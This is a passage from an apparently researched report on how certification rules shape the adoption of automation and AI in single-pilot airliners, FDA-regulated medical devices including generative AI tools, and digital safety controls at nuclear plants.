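Rutten and colleagues also considered using either a member of the cabin crew or a pilot on the ground as a backup. The crew member would need regular practice to stay proficient, and the ground pilot would depend on a secure and reliable radio link. The airline would save nothing if each flight had its own ground pilot throughout. They concluded that an airliner with one pilot must in practice be able to fly itself, with the pilot there mainly to monitor it and make decisions when something unexpected happens. Going from two pilots to one is therefore technically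 close to going from two to none.

### The argument since June 2025

EASA has turned its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. Airlines would first use the new equipment with two pilots aboard, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if data from those flights showed a safety benefit. This may be the only way to collect convincing evidence, but it means that the delays from certification and capital replacement come one after the other. Manufacturers must get the new cockpit certified, and airlines must then fly it for years, before EASA can start to consider crew size.

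Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate much of the work in cruise and that new systems could make up for the absence of a second pilot. Airbus has said that it aims to manage drowsiness and incapacitation, simplify the handling of failures and allow a safe toilet break. European guidance already provides a precedent for leaving one pilot alone for short periods, as it lets the other sleep for up to 45 minutes during a flight. Pilots' unions opposed the removal of the flight engineer, but the removal did not lead to the accidents they feared.

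The fullest statement of the unions' case is *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper that the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted to the United Nations aviation agency in August 2025. The federations argue that two pilots catch each other's errors, share the work in an emergency and can take over from each other. They also argue that junior pilots learn by flying alongside senior ones, which no warning system could replace. They say the proposal solves no safety problem and exists to cut labour costs.

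Unions have jobs to protect, but the study for EASA supports their main points about cross-checking and incapacitation. It does not support their stronger claim that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot, because the researchers never saw the automation. In December 2026, the transport workers' federation ITF joined the pilots' campaign for at least two pilots on every passenger aircraft, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

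American policy on single-pilot flying has moved in both directions, though only for business jets. In September 2026 the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, because of safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' training and operating conditions (Aviation Week, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations*). A month later the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said that extra training and changes to the aircraft could justify a new route to approval (Ryan 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

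Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that can do everything the second pilot does, so not all of the delay since the manufacturers' proposal can be counted as certification lag. Certification may still have discouraged companies from building one, since they would have to pay for years of development without knowing what evidence a regulator would accept.

### An automatic landing system that won approval

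Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, got a much more ambitious automated system certified by limiting when it operates. The system, Autoland, can take over a small aircraft whose pilot has become incapacitated and land it with no help from anyone aboard. The FAA first approved it in May 2020, for the Piper M600, a six-seat aircraft with one turboprop engine. Approvals for the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet followed within months.

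A passenger can start Autoland with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. The system chooses an airport by comparing distance, weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It radios controllers, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A conscious pilot can switch it off at any time.

Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 near Denver, in a Beechcraft King Air 200 whose owner had retrofitted the system. The aircraft lost cabin pressure, and Autoland engaged automatically. The two pilots aboard were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they left the system on and watched it land the aircraft safely. The flight showed that the whole sequence works outside a test programme, but it did not test the case Garmin designed the system for, in which nobody aboard can fly the aircraft.

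Autoland was easier to approve because it is meant to take over only when the pilot cannot fly, so the FAA did not have to decide whether it was as good as a healthy pilot. When the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative is usually a crash, so even an imperfect system improves the odds. The main new danger is that it might activate when nobody needs it, but a pilot can cancel it. The FAA's numerical safety targets are also looser for small aircraft, allowing up to one catastrophic failure per million flight hours for the simplest single-engine types.

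An airliner with one pilot would use similar technology under much harder conditions. Rutten and colleagues found that many of the support systems studied for lone pilots closely resemble automatic descent and landing systems already in service. But on such an airliner the system would replace the second pilot as a safeguard, so it would have to match that pilot's record. Near the ground, it would also have to detect the lone pilot's incapacitation almost instantly.

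### Where standards for machine learning stand

EASA classifies aviation AI into levels by how much the human does. Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to a decision. At Level 1, AI helps a person gather information or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA published its first proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them (Level 2). According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. Level 3 has only a concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June. The paper also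 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The FAA's roadmap contains no equivalent proposal. The agency plans to begin with low-risk uses and build its methods from experience. It also insists that AI "cannot be a copilot", because the designer must remain accountable for what the system does. A manufacturer could still automate a copilot's tasks, but it would have to certify each one as a function of the aircraft.

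Engineers also need an equivalent of DO-178C for learned systems. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) records that the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and the committee then aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

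The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also stops at Level C in the table above, so a manufacturer could use it for a network whose failure would add substantially to the crew's work, but not for one whose failure could bring the aircraft down. It would not cover using today's frontier models to replace a pilot, both because their training relies heavily on predicting text and on reinforcement learning and because a pilot's job includes tasks at Level A. EUROCAE plans to finish a study in mid-2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

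Designers can partly get around the limit by pairing a network with a simple conventional program that checks its output and takes over if the output is unsafe. The checker must then meet the higher assurance level. This works well where engineers can define "unsafe" in advance, for example as flying too slowly or too close to the ground. It works much less well for decisions that require judgement, such as choosing where to divert with a sick passenger and a storm ahead.

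EASA expects fully autonomous airliners to reach the market around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). If every new airliner from that date were autonomous and airliners lasted 25 years, half the fleet would still need pilots in 2062. The forecast predates the most recent advances in AI, and autonomous airliners could arrive sooner, but for now the cockpit AI closest to being used only gives advice. In September 2026, EASA chose one such system, which helps crews compare their options in an emergency, as a finalist in a competition. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decision.

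## How has medical device approval shaped the use of AI in medicine?

Aviation regulators are still drafting their first standards for machine learning, but the FDA has been authorising medical devices that use AI since 1995. Its public list had reached 1,614 entries by September 2026. Partly because of the approval rules, most of these devices do one narrow job, such as measuring an organ on a scan or flagging a suspected stroke. The FDA has authorised nothing that could do a doctor's general work of questioning a patient, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment.

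### The American routes compared

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older one. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) reports that 96% of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025 had come through this route.

| Route | When it applies | Main evidence | FDA's target for its own review | Share of AI devices, July 2025 |
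|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | An equivalent device is already on the market | Comparison with that device and performance tests, sometimes with clinical data | 90 days | 96% |
| De Novo | No equivalent exists, but the risks are manageable | Proof that benefits outweigh risks and that specific controls can contain the risks, often with clinical data | 150 days | 3% |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific proof of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | 1% |

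The targets exclude the time the FDA spends waiting for a company to answer its questions, so a 510(k) tends to take four to six months in all and a De Novo request closer to a year. Collecting the evidence can take much longer than the review, especially if it requires a clinical trial. In the 2025 financial year, a large company paid fees of about $24,000 for a 510(k), $162,000 for a De Novo request and $541,000 for premarket approval.

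### Why the 510(k) route favours narrow tools

In a 510(k), a company compares its new device with an older one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology only if the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

AI for detecting eye disease shows how a new kind of device gets its first predicate. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. No equivalent device existed, so the maker used the De Novo route. In the maker's trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. Two years later a competitor,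 Eyenuk, obtained 510(k) clearance for its EyeArt system, citing IDx-DR as the predicate. Eyenuk still ran its own trial, but it did not have to persuade the FDA that a computer could safely do this job.

A general medical model has no such predecessor. Its developer could cite one predicate for reading retinas and another for reading chest X-rays, but none for answering whatever a doctor asks. The FDA also doesn't let a company combine the intended use of one predicate with the technology of another, so a developer can't cite a dose calculator for its product's intended use and a chatbot for its technology.

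Even if every use had a predicate, the evidence required would grow with the number of uses. Suppose that each use needs 300 test scans and that three radiologists must label each scan. One use then takes 900 readings, and 50 uses take 45,000. It makes sense to get the most profitable use cleared first and apply for others later.

But regulation only partly explains why the tools are narrow. Until a few years ago, developers trained most medical AI on labelled examples of a single task, so narrow tools were also what they knew how to build.

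### What the FDA's list shows

The FDA authorised only ten AI devices in the first decade covered by its list. By Lenz's count, it authorised 253 in 2024. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports 331 for 2025, the highest for any year and about 30% more than in 2024. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports the total of 1,614 from the update of 4 September 2026.

Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Cardiology came second in 2025, with 9%. Hospitals already store scans as digital files, which gives developers plenty of training data and lets them test a tool on old cases without involving a patient. Radiology also has many predicates, the existing devices to which developers can compare a new one when seeking clearance. Software that automatically processes radiological images was the most common category among the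 211 devices the FDA added to the list in July 2025, with 58 clearances, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

Each entry in the FDA's list is an authorisation, so a new version of an old product can add to the total. The FDA compiles the list partly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list may omit some devices.

Even so, approval does not appear to have been a bottleneck for every kind of medical AI. In 2025 the FDA authorised more than six AI devices a week. A review takes several months, compared with five to nine years to certify a new aircraft type. Replacing equipment also adds little delay when the tool is software that runs on a hospital's existing computers, though AI built into a scanner has to wait until the hospital buys a new scanner. Authorisation does not guarantee that doctors will use a tool.

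The list omits products that companies never built because they expected approval to be too difficult. Its length also partly reflects how little evidence the FDA requires. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for studies of every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The others may still have been tested, since companies often measure accuracy on stored scans and submit the results without registering a trial. But if the FDA had required evidence of better outcomes, it would surely have cleared far fewer devices.

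### Why a general model is harder to approve

A company can completely describe the input to a narrow image tool, for example as a CT scan of an adult's head. It can then collect a representative sample of such scans and measure how often the tool is wrong. If the tool makes no errors on n independent cases, the company can be 95% confident that the tool's true error rate is below about 3/n, which is one error per 1,000 for a sample of 3,000 scans.

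This calculation works only if the test cases resemble the cases the device will be used on. Nobody has a representative sample of everything patients might type into a medical chatbot, and the questions may change once people learn what it can do. A developer could test 3,000 questions about headaches and learn little about how the model handles drug interactions.

A generative model may also give different answers to the same question, or change its advice when a patient rewords a sentence. Testers therefore have to repeat each question and judge free-text answers, several of which may be acceptable and some subtly dangerous. Long conversations are harder to test because the use that the FDA has to judge can change partway through. A chatbot may begin with general facts about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the patient not to go to hospital.

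Updates are another difficulty. Many device makers build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and supplies. The supplier may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device maker remains responsible for safety but may not know exactly what has changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other parts that can change a product's behaviour, including its prompts, guardrails and how it retrieves information.

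In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that some device makers were going ahead with generative AI while others waited for guidance. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told it that most generative tools stay just outside what the FDA regulates, for example by handling administrative work, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." This is one lawyer's impression, but it describes how approval can hold back a technology without the FDA rejecting any applications. The case that approval is a bottleneck is therefore much stronger for general models than for the narrow tools that dominate the list.

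### Approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make certain updates to a device without a new application for each one. In the plan, which it submits with its application to market the device, the company describes the intended changes, how it will test them and why they would not make the device unsafe. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make any change that falls within it and passes the tests. For example, the maker of an X-ray tool might get permission in advance to retrain it on images from more hospitals, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of tests does not fall.

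The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make pre-specified changes to a device without a new submission, in 2020. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve them in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The FDA's database records whether each cleared device has a plan, but its list of AI devices does not, so the list can't be used to count the AI devices that have one.

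These plans suit changes that a company can foresee. They cannot extend a device to a new intended use, and it is hard to describe in advance how next year's frontier model will differ from this year's. A plan could instead specify tests that any replacement model must pass. That would make updates much faster, but only if the tests can catch new kinds of error as well as known ones.

### Has the FDA cleared a language model?

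UpDoc (2026), a California company, announced FDA clearance on 25 June for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. But in September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database confirms the clearance. The agency received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device as a drug dose calculator on 23 December, 85 days later. It also authorised a change control plan. The law firm McGuireWoods ties the June announcement to this clearance.

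UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for changing the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software works out the next instruction from the doctor's settings. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin program with the same intended use.

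The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an insulin calculator, does not mention a language model. It lists a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", and refers to deterministic dosing logic, meaning that the same data always produce the same dose. The FDA required no clinical study and relied on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and doctors could use the product safely. Welldoc's BlueStar, another insulin calculator, took 322 days to clear in 2022 and 2023, and its FDA record lists two clinical trials.

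The evidence that UpDoc contains a language model comes from the company and from earlier press coverage. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, cites a 2024 report that UpDoc's technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Innolitics infers that the language model turns a patient's words into structured data, that fixed code calculates the dose, and that the model then explains the result.

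UpDoc's claim and the department's statement can both be true if the department counts only devices whose medical function depends on generative AI, but the spokesperson did not say how it counts. The absence of a language-model device from the FDA's list is weak evidence that none was cleared, because in July 2025 the FDA said it would identify such devices only in a future update and encouraged companies to disclose them in their public summaries. The FDA appears to have cleared a product that the company says contains a language model, but not to have cleared a language model to make medical decisions.

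UpDoc's design makes approval much easier because the language model cannot generate a dose. The model could still record a spoken glucose reading of 150 as 115, and the dosing code would treat that number as correct. Under the change control plan, UpDoc may add languages, new insulin products and new ways of entering data, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic. The plan does not list replacing the language model as a permitted change.

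More ambitious products are in development. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted "breakthrough" status to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Breakthrough status gives a company more contact with the agency and priority in review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

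On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is the agency's most detailed account so far of how a general model might be approved. But it is not even draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do everything the paper describes.

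#### Judging the risk

The FDA would judge each function on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. At the lowest level of independence, software only gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease. At the second it directs someone towards an action, at the third it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone.

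*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) includes examples from the FDA's discussion paper. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only gives advice. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is ranked as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

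Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it count as mere information. The FDA may also treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. Excessive caution would also count against a device, because a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would do harm even though it never missed an emergency.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the scheme doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the existing device classes. A company reading the FDA's paper still can't tell how large a study it needs.

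#### Testing competence

The FDA is considering an approach to AI that it calls competency-based evaluation, which is similar to how trainee doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of a trainee's knowledge rather than testing them on every case they might meet, and watch them work under supervision before letting them practise.

The company would first run benchmark tests on the finished product, not the underlying foundation model. The paper proposes ten areas to test, and the company would choose those relevant to the device's use and risk. The ten include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, staying within the permitted subject, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when users reword a question. Another language model might grade the answers if it were independent and suitably qualified.

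The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the device on past patient records, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from staff. It could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge how the device handles real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study, which could save a company years.

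An exam is a less reliable test of a language model than of a doctor. It can predict a doctor's work on untested cases because human skills tend to go together. A doctor who can explain a rare drug interaction, for example, can probably also read a dosage table. A language model's abilities are less even, so a high average may hide mistakes that no competent doctor would make. Published test questions may also have been in the model's training data. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the more basic problem that the FDA does not explain how a company should decide what score is good enough.

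#### Moving evidence to after the sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Device makers could watch for declining performance, repeat the benchmark tests at intervals and have clinicians review samples of real conversations. If a supplier changed the foundation model, the device maker could rerun the original tests.

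This would shorten the certification lag and produce evidence from real patients. Innolitics argues that a study before approval tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, and may bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Innolitics sells approval services to such companies, but its point about versions is sound when models change every few months.

The monitoring might not happen. Lunde's figures suggest that clearance gives companies little reason to study patients' outcomes. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The agency is trying a version of this trade in its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect data from patients before their devices are authorised. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

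#### Foundation models and agents

The FDA is considering voluntary "master files" for foundation models. A developer such as OpenAI or Google could confidentially give the agency information about a model's design, training data, known medical failures and future updates. A device maker could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. Drug regulation already allows this for components. For example, the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its formula without revealing it to the company that fills the capsule.

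A master file could save the FDA from reviewing the same background information for every product built on one model, but it would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose anything. Medicine is only a small part of their business, and promising to give notice of updates could slow the rest of it.

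The FDA proposes an extra benchmark for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It would test whether the agent stays within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The agency proposes no separate rules for agents but asks whether they need more oversight.

#### The response

RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales but wants them refined, and wants software that is not legally a medical device left out (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are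 best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). Developers who build on somebody else's model may be less able to do so.

Final FDA guidance on generative AI could be years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its final guidance on change control plans in December 2024. At the same pace, the generative AI guidance would be final in about 2032. The agency may move faster this time. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 financial year. Companies can also apply before the guidance is final, as the makers of the first devices with change control plans did.

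### The European route

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. EU rules that took effect in 2021 moved most software used for diagnosis or treatment into classes that need this assessment. The EU has no direct counterpart to the 510(k). A company can use data from an equivalent device but must still produce a clinical evaluation of its own product. Certification commonly takes 12 to 18 months, several times as long as a typical 510(k).

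The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

A slower approval process has not always been more cautious. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. In 2025 a German company announced the certification of Prof. Valmed, a language-model assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions. Its task is much more open-ended than UpDoc's, though the doctor still makes the decision.

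## Why do nuclear plants still run on analogue controls?

The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software in 85 days, but the NRC took more than three years to approve Limerick's digital safety controls, even though their basic job is simple. They compare measurements with fixed limits and act when a measurement passes one.

A nuclear plant's instrumentation and control consists of sensors, the logic that interprets their readings, and the signals that this logic sends to pumps, valves and control rods. Some of it runs the plant from minute to minute, for example by adjusting the flow of water or the speed of the turbine. The safety systems are idle for most of the plant's life, but if the reactor overheats or loses coolant, they insert the control rods to stop the chain reaction, inject cooling water and close valves to keep radioactive material inside. People could die if these systems had a fault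 during an accident, whereas a fault in the turbine controls usually costs the owner money.

Owners replaced ordinary plant controls much earlier than safety systems. Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina had a digital system for its main plant controls by late 1998. According to POWER, component failures in the old system had often shut a reactor down twice a year, while equipment failures in the new one had caused no shutdowns. Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011) reported that all 104 reactors then operating in the United States had been built with analogue controls, and that Oconee's first reactor had only just become the first of them to convert a large part of its safety systems to digital.

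An analogue safety channel carries a measurement as a voltage or current, and a circuit responds when the signal passes a set limit. A digital channel turns the measurement into a number, and a program compares it with the limit. Plants use several channels in either case. Oconee's new system shuts the reactor down when any two of its four channels detect a problem, so one faulty channel cannot cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

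### What an owner has to prove

Qualification starts with the hardware. Engineers artificially age sample equipment, then expose it to the heat, humidity and radiation it might meet in an accident. They shake it to simulate an earthquake and check that nearby radios and large electric motors do not disturb its signals. Keeping the qualification up to date is harder for digital equipment, because manufacturers stop making particular chips long before a reactor closes, and a substitute part may need new tests.

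As in aviation, the owner relies on records that link the software's requirements, code and tests, and on checks by people who did not write the code, because software cannot be tested on a shaking table. The NRC also looks at how the tests are done. At Oconee, the French supplier, Areva, wanted to use its own simulation tool for part of the checking, but the NRC had not reviewed the tool and would not accept it in place of the usual validation tests. For Limerick, NRC inspectors examined the quality-assurance work and validation tests of the supplier, Westinghouse.

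The owner must also show that the channels are independent. Separate cabinets and power supplies stop many faults from spreading between analogue channels. Digital channels also exchange data, and a corrupted message could carry a fault from one to another. At Limerick, each of the four channels sends its results to voting logic in all four divisions of the system, so the designers had to prevent one channel's failure from disabling the rest.

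Finally, the owner needs a licence amendment. A plant's technical specifications set out what equipment must be working while the reactor runs and how often staff must test it. Limerick's owner, Constellation, had to have the sections on its protection instruments rewritten and get approval to drop several routine tests.

### Four copies of one bug

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent backups at once. Software can cause this because identical channels normally run identical programs.

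Suppose that each of four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and that two must respond to shut the reactor down. The system fails only if at least three channels fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about

4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4 in a billion.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the emergency triggers a bug present in all four channels. The system's chance of failure becomes 25,000 times higher, at about 1 in 10,000. Making each processor ten times more reliable would hardly change this. Four separate analogue channels could therefore give better protection than four digital ones, even if each digital channel were more reliable.

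Real analogue channels are not perfectly independent either. A technician can set all four to the wrong limit, for example, or the designer may have misunderstood how an accident would unfold. But *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper by the NRC's senior staff official, gives two reasons why regulators worry less about analogue systems. They contain no software, and each can combine fewer functions than a digital system can. If a single digital platform handles shutdown, emergency cooling and containment, one bug might disable all three.

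The 1 in 10,000 figure in the example is invented, and regulators have no good way to replace it with a real one. Dorman concluded that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of these failures with confidence.

### The demand for a diverse backup

In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy on common-cause failures in digital systems that did not require estimating their probability. An applicant had to assume that such a failure disabled the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup, meaning another way to protect the reactor that the same fault was unlikely to affect. The backup did not have to meet every standard for safety equipment. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls for the most important functions.

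This is a reasonable response to a risk nobody can measure, but it is expensive. The owner may have to buy a second system based on different technology, maintain it and train operators to use it. Engineers must reanalyse every accident assuming that the main system has failed, and show that the backup will not start pumps or open valves at the wrong moment. At Oconee, Duke added diverse systems for injecting cooling water, and Nuclear News reported that such systems can change how operators should run the equipment. A plant that keeps its analogue controls avoids this extra work and expense.

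The industry wanted the NRC to relax the policy. In 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, sent the NRC a paper, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, arguing that the concerns behind the 1993 policy came from the technology of the time and no longer applied. According to the American Nuclear Society, an earlier review committee had judged the policy correct and common-cause software failures credible.

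The NRC's commissioners approved a more flexible policy in May 2023, following Dorman's proposal. An owner may now use risk analysis to argue that a particular failure would add little to the danger, or that measures other than a diverse backup deal with it adequately. The NRC kept the requirement for separate displays and manual controls. Its staff also said they could not accept a numerical claim that good design had made a bug less likely in the most important systems, so better software alone is not enough to remove the backup.

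### New plants that used software from the start

Three plants outside the United States help separate the effects of certification from those of capital turnover. All three were new, so their owners had no old controls to replace.

The first is Darlington, a four-reactor plant near Toronto. Each reactor had two independent shutdown systems, one that dropped rods into the core and one that injected a liquid to absorb neutrons. In both, software decided when to shut down the reactor. According to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston's survey of industrial uses of mathematical methods for checking software, the Canadian regulator said in June 1982 that it had no objection to this in principle. By 1987 it was no longer confident enough in the result to license the plant.

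The software had passed extensive tests, but many of the documents that should have explained its design did not exist. The regulator brought in the computer scientist David Parnas, whose method required three teams. One wrote tables describing what the software should do, another worked out from the code what it actually did, and the third compared the two. They did almost all of this by hand. The regulator allowed the first reactor to run at 1% power in November 1989 and at full power in February 1990.

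*Parnas Tables*, an account by Kelly, an engineer who worked on the checks, puts their cost at more than $18 million. Kelly also estimated that interest on the plant's construction cost was about $1.8 million a day, so ten days of delay cost about as much as the checks. The regulator still required the owner to rewrite the software, because any later change to the original version would have been too hard to check.

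Kelly thought that the money had brought no increase in safety. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, acknowledge that the first round was extremely costly, but argue that the owner and regulator learned from it how to produce software that was easier to check and maintain. Both accounts suggest that the delay arose because the engineering records were poor and nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as good enough. Darlington might have started running sooner if more detailed rules had been settled earlier.

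Britain's Sizewell B had a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system that did not use computers. In October 1991 an energy minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, described one of the checks, which analysed the finished code without running it. The plant began supplying electricity in February 1995, less than seven years after construction started. The rules added a great deal of engineering work, but there is little sign that they delayed the plant for long.

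British practice has not changed much since. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) describes a similar independent check that Hinkley Point C must pass before it loads fuel. When the British regulator ONR assessed another reactor design, it found significant shortfalls in the evidence for the digital platform, but judged that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity.

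The worst delay was at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland. Construction began in 2005 with a planned start in 2009, but the reactor did not enter regular operation until 2023. In December 2008 the head of STUK, the Finnish regulator, complained to Areva, the reactor's builder, that he could see no real progress on the design of the control and protection systems. STUK approved the systems' overall architecture only in 2014. It also required an automatic hardwired backup in case the digital controls failed completely, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

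The regulator's demands made the design harder, but the main failure was in engineering and project management, since Areva started building before the design was finished. The controls were one important cause of the 14-year delay, but the plant also had trouble with its concrete, its pipes and, near the end, its feedwater pumps.

### Oconee and Diablo Canyon

By the time Oconee applied to convert its safety systems, plants in France, Germany, Japan and several other countries already ran all-digital protection systems. The NRC had concluded in May 2000 that American plants could apply to use Areva's Teleperm XS platform (NRC, 2010). But that was a general review of the technology, and each plant still needed approval for its own design.

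Duke approved the project internally in 2003 and applied to the NRC in 2006. It soon withdrew the application because the NRC wanted final documents and Areva was still designing the software and hardware. Duke applied again in January 2008 and got approval two years later, after 142 document submissions and four NRC audits. In spring 2011, workers installed the $250 million system on the first reactor, 11 years after the platform's approval.

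Nuclear Engineering International attributes the slow review mainly to Duke and Areva, who had departed from the NRC's established guidance without giving the agency enough information to judge the alternatives. The NRC also contributed to the delay, because it was writing new guidance during the review and had never assessed a full replacement of this kind. The platform had also changed since 2000, so Areva had to explain the differences.

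PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, applied in October 2011 to replace an ageing protection system that was already partly digital. The NRC did not approve the replacement until December 2016. Six months earlier, PG&E had announced that it would close both reactors by 2025, and it never installed the new system. The slow review reduced the project's value, but the decision to close the plant ended the project. California later extended the plant's life, which shows how hard it is for an owner to know whether such an investment will pay off.

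### Limerick

Limerick's two reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990, and their licences run until 2044 and 2049. Constellation applied to replace their safety controls on 26 September 2022. The NRC accepted the application for review that December and approved it on 2 January 2026.

The new Westinghouse system at Limerick replaces the analogue controls of six older systems. Those systems shut down the reactor, seal off the reactor and its containment, run two sets of cooling equipment, inject a neutron-absorbing liquid in an emergency, and stop the recirculation pumps during certain sudden changes in pressure. Oconee had already moved its shutdown and emergency systems to digital equipment, but Limerick's project is the first to combine so many analogue safety systems into one.

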